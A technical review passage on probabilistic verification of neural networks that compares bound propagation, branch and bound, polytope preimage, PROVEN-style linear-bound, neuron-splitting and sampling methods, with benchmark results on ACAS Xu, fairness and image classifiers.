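Bound propagation takes a range for each input and computes a range that must contain the output. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron adds up values $z_j$ with weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$, and each $z_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The smallest possible sum is then

$$\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j\,l_j+\sum_{j:\,w_j<0} w_j\,u_j+b,$$

and swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the largest. ReLU never decreases, so it turns a range $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. Applying these two rules layer by layer produces a range for the output.

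The example network $y=1.9-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ should never produce a negative output. On the whole unit square, the sum lies between 0 and 2, so $y$ lies between −0.1 and 1.9. These bounds don't show that the square is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On the lower left quarter, where both inputs are at most 0.5, the sum is at most 1, so $y$ is at least 0.9 and the quarter is safe.

The ranges are always valid but often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as if they could vary independently. Suppose $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and a network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The true output is always 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output only between 0 and 2.

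CROWN, a method from 2018, reduces this problem by bounding the output with linear functions of the input instead of two constants. A ReLU whose input range $[l,u]$ doesn't include both signs is already linear. If the range does include both, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight, until only the inputs remain. This gives a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the output. A linear function on a box takes its extreme values at corners, so numerical bounds are then easy to compute. For the network above, CROWN gets $(x+1)-x=1$, which is exact.

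The slope α can be chosen freely. CROWN sets it to 0 if $|l|\ge|u|$ and to 1 otherwise. For a single ReLU on the range $[-3,2]$, the lower bound is therefore 0, but on the smaller range $[-1,2]$ the slope switches to 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Boetius and colleagues point out that splitting a box can thus temporarily make a bound worse, but they prove that CROWN's bounds on a ReLU network still converge to the true output as the box shrinks to a point.

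### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius and colleagues' algorithm PV ("probabilistic verification") combines bound propagation with splitting. (The final version of their paper is titled *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2025).) To bound a violation probability, PV starts with one undecided box that contains all permitted inputs, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats four steps.

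1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, many at a time so that the processor can handle them in parallel.
2. Bound the network's output on each box with CROWN.
3. If every input in a box violates the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every input is safe, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input, and put both halves back among the undecided boxes.

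Step 3 requires an input distribution with a formula for the probability of a box. The cut in step 4 depends on the type of input. PV halves a bounded continuous range. It cuts an unbounded range at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the remainder is too improbable to matter. For a categorical input such as class of work, it separates one category from the rest.

The example network shows how the bounds change from round to round. Each round halves both sides of every undecided box, which is easier to follow than cutting one side at a time. Interval arithmetic is enough here because the ranges it computes are exact for this network.

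| Round | Side of each box | Undecided boxes | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0% | 1.56% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 0% | 1.17% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 7 | 0.29% | 0.98% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 13 | 0.37% | 0.68% |
| 7 | 1/128 | 25 | 0.40% | 0.56% |

In the first three rounds, only the box at the corner (1, 1) stays undecided, because $x_1+x_2$ is below 1.9 throughout the other boxes. In round 4, the two boxes next to it also straddle the line $x_1+x_2=1.9$. In round 5, three boxes lie entirely inside the violating triangle for the first time, so the lower bound rises above zero. The true fraction of violating inputs is 0.5%.

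Five rounds are enough to decide whether the network meets each threshold from the first section. The upper bound of 0.98% shows that it meets the 1% limit, and the lower bound of 0.29% shows that it exceeds the 0.1% limit. The same boxes work for another input distribution, since only their probabilities change. If each input has density $2x$, the boxes of round 5 give a range from 1.11% to 3.55%, which contains the true violation probability of 1.9%.

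For a requirement that combines several probabilities, PV bounds each one separately and then applies interval arithmetic to the formula that combines them. Suppose the bounds so far put the approval rate of disadvantaged applicants between 33% and 37%, and that of advantaged applicants between 48% and 52%. Their ratio then lies between 33/52 ≈ 0.63 and 37/48 ≈ 0.77. Even the upper bound is below 0.8, so demographic parity with γ = 0.8 fails, and PV can stop without tightening the bounds on either rate.

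### Why the bounds are valid, and when PV reaches a verdict

Boxes overlap at most along their edges, which have zero probability for continuous inputs, so their probabilities can be added. Every box that PV marks as violating contains only violating inputs, so the total probability of these boxes cannot exceed the violation probability. Likewise, the total for the safe boxes cannot exceed the probability of a safe output. Both bounds therefore hold after every step, so a user can stop at any time. The gap between them is the total probability of the undecided boxes.

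The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* explains that rounding errors accumulate during bound propagation and can make a verifier's result wrong. Boetius and colleagues don't correct for these errors, though they say their approach could be extended to do so.

PV is also complete under certain conditions, meaning it reaches a verdict after finitely many steps. The ranges from bound propagation must shrink to a point as the box does, which interval arithmetic and CROWN both achieve. The splitting rule must not skip any input forever, and the selection rule must eventually select every box with positive probability.

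The specification must meet two further conditions. First, it must not hold with exact equality. The example network's violation fraction is exactly 0.5%, so if the specification requires at most 0.5%, the bounds approach the threshold from both sides without ever showing whether the specification holds. Second, the inputs whose output lies exactly on the edge of the postcondition must have zero probability. Boetius and colleagues consider both conditions mild, because a tiny change to the threshold removes the problem. Even when PV is complete, it can take a very long time, because the problem is #P-hard.

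The completeness proof does not cover the version of PV used in the main experiments. That version chooses which input to cut by estimating, with interval arithmetic, which cut would tighten the output bounds most, so it could neglect an input indefinitely. Always cutting the longest side satisfies the proof, but this solved only 8 of 18 fairness problems within 15 minutes each, while the estimate-based rule solved all 18. Cutting the longest side at every tenth split and using the estimate-based rule for the rest guarantees completeness and also solved all 18, in slightly more time. Replacing CROWN with interval arithmetic left 4 of the 18 unsolved.

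### Results on ACAS Xu

For the property φ2 and uniformly distributed inputs, Boetius and colleagues compared PV's bounds with the violation fractions computed by ProVe_SLR, a faster exact counter by Marzari and two colleagues. ProVe_SLR also uses branch and bound but produces a number only when it finishes.

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
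| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min |
| 4_9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min |
| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |

The hardware favoured ProVe_SLR, because PV ran on a ten-year-old four-core desktop processor without a graphics card, while the ProVe_SLR times come from a much newer machine that had one. But the two tools' results aren't equivalent, because after an hour PV still leaves the violation probability on network 4_3 uncertain by 0.62 percentage points.

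PV also does well against CountingProVe. Within a minute, PV put the fraction for network 2_1 between 0.17% and 2.07%, a range less than half as wide as the one CountingProVe reached in about four hours. For network 3_3, PV's upper bound after a minute was 0.84%, about a third of CountingProVe's. For 13 of 36 networks, PV found a tighter upper bound than the sampling tool ε-ProVe, and in less time. Plain sampling still reaches a narrow range much sooner than PV, but PV's bounds are certain.

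Some properties are much harder to bound. After an hour, PV had narrowed the violation fraction only to a range of 0% to 30.45% for one network on property φ7, and 0% to 15.23% for another network on φ8.

The robustness experiment repeats one that Converse and colleagues ran in 2020 with their tool SpaceScanner. SpaceScanner also gives bounds that are guaranteed to hold, but it divides the input space into polytopes, which it finds by running the network on concrete inputs and recording the conditions that each run satisfies. The experiment uses 25 reference inputs for one ACAS Xu network, five for each advisory. For each input, it perturbs the distance and the angle to the intruder uniformly by up to 5% of their full range and computes the probability of each of the five advisories, which makes 125 queries. PV narrowed each answer to within 0.1 percentage points in 21 seconds on average,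 with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues reported an average of 33 minutes on a more powerful machine.

Only two of the five inputs vary in this test, so the result is little evidence of speed on all five. The reference inputs also differ, because Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own at random. "Clear of conflict" was the most probable advisory around all 25 reference inputs, even the 20 for which the network recommends a turn. Around each of those 20, the network gave the original advisory with a probability of at most 7.5%. Boetius and colleagues note that this conflicts with Converse and colleagues' conclusion, and that 25 points are too few to establish either view.

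### Results on fairness

FairSquare (Albarghouthi et al., 2017) introduced the idea of verifying fairness by adding up the probabilities of boxes. It finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Each solver call takes more computation than a pass of bound propagation.

The 18 fairness problems come from the FairSquare paper. Three tiny networks, with one or two hidden neurons, predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age, years of education and, in one case, capital gains. Each network has to satisfy two fairness criteria under three input distributions. One is demographic parity between the sexes with γ = 0.85, and the other is the same comparison restricted to people aged 18 or over. PV solved every problem in under a minute, while FairSquare solved 14 in the 15 minutes allowed. On those 14, the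 median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 seconds for FairSquare.

Both tools found only fair networks. Their proofs were correct for the given input distributions, but those distributions give positive probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the distributions to realistic ranges, three of the 18 verdicts changed from fair to unfair, and PV could no longer decide a fourth problem within 15 minutes. All four problems involve the network that uses capital gains.

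To find PV's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. The specification is again demographic parity between the sexes in income predictions. The networks take from one to eight input variables, and each has a single layer of ten neurons.

| Input variables | Possible inputs | PV's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 s |
| 2 | 16 | 41 s |
| 3 | 382 | 121 s |
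| 4 | 38,000 | 219 s |
| 5 | 190,000 | 367 s |
| 6 | 1.7 million | 675 s |
| 7 | 31 million | 1,314 s |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | no result after an hour |

All the variables are discrete, so one can instead run the network on every possible input. This enumeration is faster than PV for up to three variables and slower for four or more. From four to seven variables, the number of possible inputs grows about 800-fold but PV's running time grows only sixfold, so PV avoids most of the work of enumeration. PV reached a verdict on seven networks and found all of them unfair.

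Network size had little effect on running time. With four variables, PV took about as long for a layer of 10,000 neurons as for a layer of ten. This may not hold for harder tasks, because the larger networks predicted income no better than the small ones and probably had equally simple decision boundaries.

### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

In the running example, the number of undecided boxes roughly doubles in each of the later rounds (3, 7, 13, 25), while the area of each box falls to a quarter, so the gap between the bounds roughly halves. The number of boxes doubles because they lie along the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions.

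With $d$ inputs, the boundary has $d-1$ dimensions, so halving every side of the boxes multiplies the number of boxes along it by about $2^{d-1}$ but only halves the gap. To make the gap $k$ times smaller, the algorithm needs roughly $k^{\,d-1}$ times as many boxes. For example, making the gap 10 times smaller takes roughly 10 times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five, and 100 million times as many with nine.

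The ACAS Xu results roughly fit this estimate. With five inputs, ten times as many boxes should narrow the gap by a factor of $10^{1/4}\approx1.8$. When PV ran on φ2 for ten minutes instead of one, the gap narrowed by a factor of 1.7 on network 4_3, 2.0 on network 5_8 and 3.2 on network 4_9.

The estimate is too pessimistic if the output hardly depends on some of the inputs, because a good splitting rule leaves those uncut. It is too optimistic for large boxes with many varying inputs, where more neurons have ranges that include both signs, CROWN's lines fit less well, and PV may have to cut boxes that contain no boundary. The approach is infeasible for images, because cutting each pixel of a 28 × 28 image just once would produce $2^{784}$ boxes.

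### Describing the safe region with polytopes

Even small boxes fit a slanted boundary badly. PV uses CROWN to compute slanted linear bounds, then reduces them to two numbers per box. Zhang and colleagues instead use the linear bounds directly to approximate the preimage of the safe outputs, which is the set of inputs that the network maps to a safe output.

Suppose an output of zero or more is safe, and CROWN gives $a\cdot x+b$ as a lower bound on the output throughout a box. Then every input in the box with $a\cdot x+b\ge0$ is safe, and these inputs form a polytope. In the running example, CROWN's lower bound on the whole square is $1.9-x_1-x_2$, so a single polytope describes the safe 99.5% of the square without any splitting, whereas seven rounds of splitting into boxes left a gap of 0.15 percentage points.

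A network with more layers needs more than one polytope. The algorithm adjusts the slopes α to make each polytope as large as possible, then splits the region in which the most safe volume is still missing. It estimates these volumes from random points, which it uses only to guide the search. Each polytope is guaranteed to be safe and the polytopes don't overlap, so their exact volumes add up to a guaranteed lower bound on the safe fraction. Computing the exact volume of a polytope takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm does it only once the estimate has reached the required proportion.

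Zhang and colleagues used this to prove two quantitative properties. The first is for a network that takes two inputs and classifies a position into one of four parking bays. Two polytopes, found in 0.94 seconds, cover 95.2% of the first bay, above the required 95%. The second is for a network that outputs advice for aircraft based on altitude and climb rates. Six polytopes, found in 5.6 seconds, cover 90.8% of a set of encounters in which "clear of conflict" is the right advice, above the required 90%.

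An earlier method computes the preimage exactly, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On nine networks of the aircraft system, it took 6,363 seconds and used 131 polytopes on average. The approximation took 11 seconds, making it more than 500 times faster, and used 12 polytopes to cover about 91% of the exact preimage, which is the safe region.

The method can also split a region by whether a chosen neuron is active, rather than along an input. This let Zhang and colleagues apply it to a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation radius of 0.08, 522 polytopes covered about 75% of the ball in 306 seconds. At a radius of 0.09, 733 polytopes covered only 16.5%. Each polytope is guaranteed to be safe, but the percentages are estimated from random points and are not guaranteed bounds.

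Polytopes inside the safe region give only a lower bound on the safe fraction. *PREMAP* (2024) extends the method to polytopes that together contain the whole safe region, which gives an upper bound. For the parking network, the inner polytopes cover 92% to 96% of the exact preimage, and the outer ones exceed it by 6% to 10%. Each set takes about one second to compute, while the exact preimage takes more than 3,100 seconds.

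### Cutting along the boundary

Li and colleagues (April 2026) also use boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. They assume Gaussian inputs and align the boxes with the axes of the distribution, so that each box's probability is easy to compute. They call these boxes probabilistic hulls.

Like PV, their algorithm always takes the most probable undecided box. It runs the network on random points in the box, instead of halving it, and discards most of the points whose outputs are far from the limit of what is safe. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points. A regression tree predicts a number by comparing one input at a time with a threshold, and each sequence of results corresponds to a smaller box. CROWN then checks each of these boxes. Because the tree places its cuts where the output changes between safe and unsafe, large uniform areas tend to stay whole. The random points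 affect only the position of the cuts, so the bounds remain certain.

Li and colleagues compared the method with ProbStar, a tool that tracks the input set and its probabilities through the layers of a ReLU network. On nine ACAS Xu networks their gap was narrower every time, between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points compared with 4.6 to 12.0. They also needed less time, between 47 and 386 seconds compared with 145 to 747, although their tool used a graphics card and ProbStar could not. (Their description of the property differs from φ2 as defined above, and the inputs are Gaussian, so these numbers are not comparable with PV's.)

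The narrower gap comes entirely from the upper bound on the violation probability. The hulls gave a better upper bound for all nine networks, but ProbStar gave a better lower bound for eight of them. On network 1_6, for example, ProbStar proved a violation probability of at least 0.28%, while the hulls gave a lower bound of zero. Both sets of bounds are certain, so someone who runs both tools can keep the better upper bound and the better lower bound.

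The comparison with branch and bound is less informative because this baseline always cuts the longest side, a rule with which Boetius and colleagues solved only 8 of the 18 fairness problems. How the hulls compare with PV at its best is unknown. Plain branch and bound reached no result on any of the nine networks in two hours. On nine networks with a different activation function, its gap was between 1.6 and 23.2 points after up to 30 minutes. The hulls always finished earlier, with gaps of 1.4 to 7.8 points.

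Li and colleagues acknowledge that better cuts don't remove the dependence on dimension. They also tested nine-input networks that control a landing rocket, and stopped refining boxes with a probability below one in a thousand. In four tests the remaining gap was 7.9, 23.1, 26.5 and 65.2 percentage points. ProbStar's gaps were wider, between 35.7 and 83.2 points, but a 65-point gap is still of little use to an engineer. *BaB-prob* (2025), which splits on neurons instead of inputs, does better in medium to high dimensions.

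## Bounding the violation probability by tracking random inputs through the network

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates a probability directly from bounds like CROWN's, which are weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. This avoids splitting the input space, which is infeasible for images. A weighted sum of 784 random inputs is only slightly harder to analyse than a weighted sum of two.

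### From a linear bound to a probability

Suppose a classifier assigns an image $x_0$ to class $c$, and let $t$ be a rival class. The margin $g(x)=f_c(x)-f_t(x)$ is the difference between their scores, so $c$ beats $t$ as long as the margin is positive. For all images within a distance $r$ of $x_0$ under the maximum norm, CROWN finds weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$ such that

$$g(x)\ \ge\ \sum_i a_i x_i+b.$$

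Let $m$ be the value of the right-hand side at $x_0$, and let $e_i$ be the noise added to pixel $i$. The margin of the noisy image is then at least $m+\sum_i a_i e_i$.

A worst-case verifier assumes that every $e_i$ takes its most harmful value, which lowers this sum by $r\sum_i|a_i|$. It certifies the radius $r$ if $m$ is larger than that. PROVEN computes how likely the sum is to stay positive. The margin is positive whenever its lower bound is, so

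$$P[g(X)>0]\ \ge\ P\Big[m+\sum_i a_i e_i>0\Big].$$

If the noise is Gaussian, the weighted sum is Gaussian too, with standard deviation $s=\sqrt{a^{\top}Ca}$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The right-hand side then equals $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $m=3s$, $c$ beats $t$ with probability at least about 99.87%.

The linear bound is valid only within the distance $r$, but Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues keep each pixel's standard deviation at or below $r/3$, so any one pixel stays in range with probability at least 99.7%. But at $r/3$, 784 independent pixels all stay in range only about 12% of the time. The Gaussian formula is therefore an approximation, and the paper writes it with an "≈". Li and colleagues avoid most of this error by starting from a box that holds more than 99.999% of the input probability.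 For 784 independent pixels, this would require a standard deviation of about $r/5.7$.

For noise that never exceeds $r$, the bound has no such gap. If the $e_i$ are independent and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\Big[m+\sum_i a_i e_i\le 0\Big]\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2r^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right)\qquad (m>0).$$

This covers one rival class. With ten classes, adding up the nine failure probabilities limits the chance that any rival wins.

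Weng and colleagues call the resulting percentage a confidence level, which is misleading because PROVEN draws no random samples. The 99.99% is a bound on how often the noise leaves the answer unchanged, and for bounded noise that bound is guaranteed to hold.

### An example with 784 inputs

Suppose all 784 weights equal 1 and each pixel's noise lies between $-r$ and $r$. In the worst case the noise lowers the sum by $784r$. To find the drop $d$ that random noise exceeds with probability at most 1 in 10,000, set Hoeffding's bound equal to that probability:

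$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\cdot 784\,r^2}\right)=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=r\sqrt{2\cdot784\cdot\ln 10{,}000}\approx 120r.$$

This is about 6.5 times smaller than the worst case, because independent errors mostly cancel. The worst case grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random drop grows only with its square root, so the ratio rises to about 13 for a colour photograph with 3,072 values. For 18 or fewer inputs of equal weight, Hoeffding's inequality at this probability is no better than the worst case, so it doesn't help with ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Unequal weights also reduce the advantage, since a sum that depends mainly on a few pixels behaves like a sum with few inputs.

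Hoeffding's inequality must cover every symmetric distribution on $[-r,r]$, so its bound is somewhat pessimistic. The true 1-in-10,000 drop is about $104r$ if each pixel moves by exactly $+r$ or $-r$ at random, and about $60r$ for uniform noise.

This advantage can disappear when the inputs are correlated. A change in lighting, for example, brightens or darkens all pixels together. If a single random number, uniform between $-r$ and $r$, shifts every pixel, the sum falls by more than $120r$ in 42% of cases rather than 1 in 10,000. A remark in the PROVEN paper suggests that the Hoeffding result extends to correlated noise if the weighted sum is symmetric, but the sum in the lighting example is symmetric and the formula fails there.

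The Gaussian formula accounts for correlation through the matrix $C$. Weng and colleagues tested it with correlated noise and got radii almost identical to those for independent noise. The correlations they chose must have been too weak to matter, so the test provides little evidence about changes in lighting.

### How much PROVEN gains over worst-case certificates

The experiments use MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with pixel values scaled to a range of width 1. The table shows the average radius that each method certifies under bounded, independent noise.

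| Network | Worst case | PROVEN, 99.99% | PROVEN, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, ReLU | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, ReLU | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
| MNIST, 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.0375 | 0.1311 | 0.2303 |
| MNIST, residual network, ReLU | 0.0175 | 0.0183 | 0.0188 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, ReLU | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 0.00265 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

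(The paper says that the noise in this experiment stays within the worst-case radius. Taken literally, this would leave nothing to prove, because the worst-case certificate already covers such noise. The comparison makes sense only if the noise can fill the larger radius, as in the theorem.)

Tolerating one failure in 10,000 makes the certified radius 3.5 times as large for the arctan network, 1.8 times for the shallow MNIST network, and only 1.1 to 1.2 times for the CIFAR-10 networks. The cancellation of errors would allow a radius up to 6.5 times as large for MNIST and up to 13 times for CIFAR-10.

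With a fixed linear bound, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% would make the radius 13 times as large, but the last column shows that the radius hardly changes for the deeper ReLU networks. As $r$ grows, CROWN's lines fit worse, and $m$ falls even though the image at the centre is the same. Once $m$ reaches zero, Hoeffding's inequality proves nothing, however low the required probability. Weng and colleagues also suspect that the gain shrinks with depth because the linear bounds get looser. On the four-layer MNIST network, PROVEN gains 2% with an older method called Fast-Lin and 34% with CROWN, which gives better bounds.

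PROVEN adds almost no computation to the worst-case analysis, so there is little reason not to run it when the noise really is independent.

### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Removing the approximation of the ReLUs tightens PROVEN's bounds. *BaB-prob* does this by picking a neuron whose input can have either sign and treating the two cases separately, so that the neuron is exactly linear in each.

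Splitting on neurons suits high-dimensional inputs because the number of cases depends on the number of uncertain neurons rather than the input dimension. For example, if a network has 784 inputs and a single hidden neuron, one split makes the network linear on each side, while boxes would have to follow a slanted boundary through 784 dimensions. However, $k$ uncertain neurons can produce up to $2^k$ cases.

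Each branch of the search is a list of sign conditions, and the algorithm bounds the probability that an input meets all of them and has a safe output. It replaces the output and each neuron's input with linear bounds that make the conditions harder to meet for the lower bound and easier to meet for the upper bound. In each case, the inputs that meet the new conditions form a polytope, whose probability is the bound. Like PV, the input-splitting algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, the algorithm adds up the bounds across branches and keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap between its bounds until the totals are tight enough to determine whether the specification holds.

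Before the first split, this is the same as PROVEN. Once a branch has no uncertain neurons left, its two bounds are equal. The search therefore always ends with a verdict, even if the violation probability exactly equals the threshold. PV may run forever in that case.

The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes. Each problem is to decide whether a network stays correct with probability at least 95% under small Gaussian noise. The last column gives the result for the better of two rules for choosing which neuron to split. The first rule, which goes through the layers from front to back, is better for most fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, the second rule, which uses a score taken from worst-case verifiers, needs up to 100 times fewer splits.

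| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| safeNLP, from the 2025 verification contest | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| ACAS Xu, from the same contest | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

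Splitting on neurons works clearly better than splitting on inputs for images, but worse for ACAS Xu. PROVEN does badly on ACAS Xu, but it takes only a few hundredths of a second.

These verdicts are not certain, however. The proofs assume that the algorithm knows each polytope's exact probability, which is slow to compute for many Gaussian inputs. The experiments instead estimate it from random samples, and the paper reports a confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems. Plain sampling also gives a statistical result, with much less work. It needs about 50,000 random inputs to estimate the violation probability to within one percentage point at 99.99% confidence. The paper's own check on toy networks used a sampling tool as the ground truth. Neuron splitting would offer something that sampling can't if it computed the polytope probabilities with guaranteed error bounds.

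### Other ways to track a distribution

Semidefinite relaxation needs the least information about the noise. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) starts with an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least $p$, which Chebyshev's inequality can provide from the mean and covariance alone. It replaces each ReLU with quadratic constraints and computes a second ellipsoid that contains all the resulting outputs. If the second ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the output is safe with probability at least $p$. But this is a worst-case check over the input ellipsoid, so it ignores the tendency of independent errors to cancel. With 784 independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, an ellipsoid with $p=0.95$ extends about 29 standard deviations in every direction, while a weighted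 sum of the inputs falls more than 1.6 of its own standard deviations below its mean only 5% of the time. The paper's experiments used networks with two inputs and one hidden layer. In the experiments of *BaB-prob*, the semidefinite method confirmed none of the 49 true specifications for toy networks, and it ran out of memory or time on larger ones.

The characteristic function of a random quantity $X$, $\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$, determines its whole distribution and exists even for noise without a mean or variance, such as the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses exact formulas for how this function changes under a weighted sum and a single ReLU. To combine neurons, however, it multiplies their characteristic functions as if the neurons were independent, which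 they are not when they share inputs. For the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ from the previous section, this spreads a constant output between 0 and 2, just as interval arithmetic does. Computing the integrals adds numerical error, and the result is an estimate rather than a bound. On random networks with ten hidden neurons, the computed probability was off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average at about 18 seconds per network, and by 10 points at the fastest setting. The reference values came from running 10,000 random inputs through each network, which is both quicker and more accurate.

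Probabilistic abstract interpretation divides the possible values at each layer into categories, such as negative, zero and positive, and tracks only the probability of each category. Zhang and Wiklicky explain in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) that the classical theory behind many worst-case verifiers gives safe answers, while the probabilistic version describes the average case. The probabilistic version loses safety when it converts categories back to values, because it spreads each category's probability evenly over its members. Their follow-up, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), replaces the categories with fitted curves or clusters of inputs. With K-means clusters, the method sends a whole cluster wherever its centre goes, so it can miss small violating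 regions. If the unit square from the first section formed one cluster, its centre would satisfy the specification and the computed violation probability would be 0, not 0.5%. The follow-up uses only toy examples and leaves real networks to future work.

### Networks that are random themselves

So far the network has been a fixed function, but some networks give randomly varying outputs for the same input. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and a Monte Carlo dropout network switches off random neurons on each run. Averaging over many runs of either network gives an estimate of its uncertainty.

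For a Bayesian neural network, it matters whether a specification limits the probability of failure on each input separately or the probability of failure on any input at all. Suppose a network has ten equally likely settings of its weights, and each setting fails on a different one of ten inputs. On each input, a random setting is correct with probability 90%, but the probability that a random setting is correct on all ten is zero. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, prefer the first kind of specification, because people use these networks by averaging over the weights.

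Their general form also allows for uncertainty about the input distribution. Let φ turn an input distribution $p_0$ into the distribution of the network's output, and let ψ be a number computed from that output distribution. The specification is

$$\forall p_0\in\mathcal{P}_0:\ \psi(\varphi(p_0))\le 0.$$

The set $\mathcal{P}_0$ might contain all noise distributions with a given range and sufficiently thin tails, so the engineer does not have to choose one. If $\mathcal{P}_0$ contains a single distribution and the network is deterministic, the form includes the probabilistic specifications that PROVEN checks.

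Berrada and colleagues verify the specification by bounding the largest possible value of ψ. They separate the network into layers and add a penalty for any mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's input. The penalty can be any function of the neurons' values, whereas in standard Lagrangian duality it is linear. Every choice of function gives a valid upper bound. The best choice gives the exact maximum when ψ is an average over outputs, but finding that function is intractable in general.

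A small example in the paper asks for the average of $e^{-X}$, where $X$ is a random output between 0 and 1. The range alone gives an upper bound of 1. A linear penalty also takes the average of $X$ into account and lowers the bound to about 0.66, while the true value is 0.61. (The paper prints a bound of 0.37, which is below the true value, because the calculation overlooks that restricting $X$ to this range lowers its average.)

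The main experiments concern detectors that should identify unfamiliar images even after small worst-case perturbations. The measure is the chance that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. For the largest dropout network, which has 11.8 million neurons, Berrada and colleagues raised the guaranteed value from 0% to 29.5%. Random guessing achieves 50%, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The attacks they tried only lowered the value to 67.4%, which suggests that the network performs much better than the bound guarantees. On smaller Bayesian networks, they raised the share of digits with certified answers from 60.2% to 74.6% in one case.

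In a separate test, the noise was known only to have a limited range and thin tails. Using the information about the tails as well as the range raised the guaranteed value from 5.4% to 23.2%. Berrada and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on the ranges computed beforehand for each layer. The method also requires distributions with a bounded range, so they cut off the Gaussian weights of their Bayesian networks at three standard deviations.

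## Estimating the violation probability from random samples

Plain sampling often beat the methods discussed in the last three sections. It needs only the network's outputs. We draw inputs from the input distribution, run the network on each, and record whether the output violates the property. The result is a statistical bound on the violation probability, and the main decisions are how many inputs to draw and when to stop.

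### Each run as a coin flip

Let $p$ be the violation probability. A run on a random input is like one flip of a coin that lands on "violation" with probability $p$. If the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the chance of exactly $k$ violations in $n$ runs is

$$\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The formula depends on the network only through $p$. For the same $p$, reaching a given accuracy therefore takes as many draws for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, as for an image classifier with millions of neurons. Each draw requires running the network once, so a slower network takes proportionally longer to test. Unlike PV, sampling does not require finding the boundary between safe and violating inputs.

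The number of draws needed does depend on the accuracy required. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding formula from the section on counting gives 18,445 draws for an error of one percentage point and about 1.8 million for a tenth of a point. Because the formula holds for every possible $p$, including values near ½, where the count varies most, it gives far more draws than needed when violations are rare.

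The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial formula directly. For a chance of error δ, its upper end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer violations would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which $k$ or more would. Both ends are quantiles of the beta distribution:

$$\big[\,B(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k,\,n-k+1),\;\; B(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\,k+1,\,n-k)\,\big].$$

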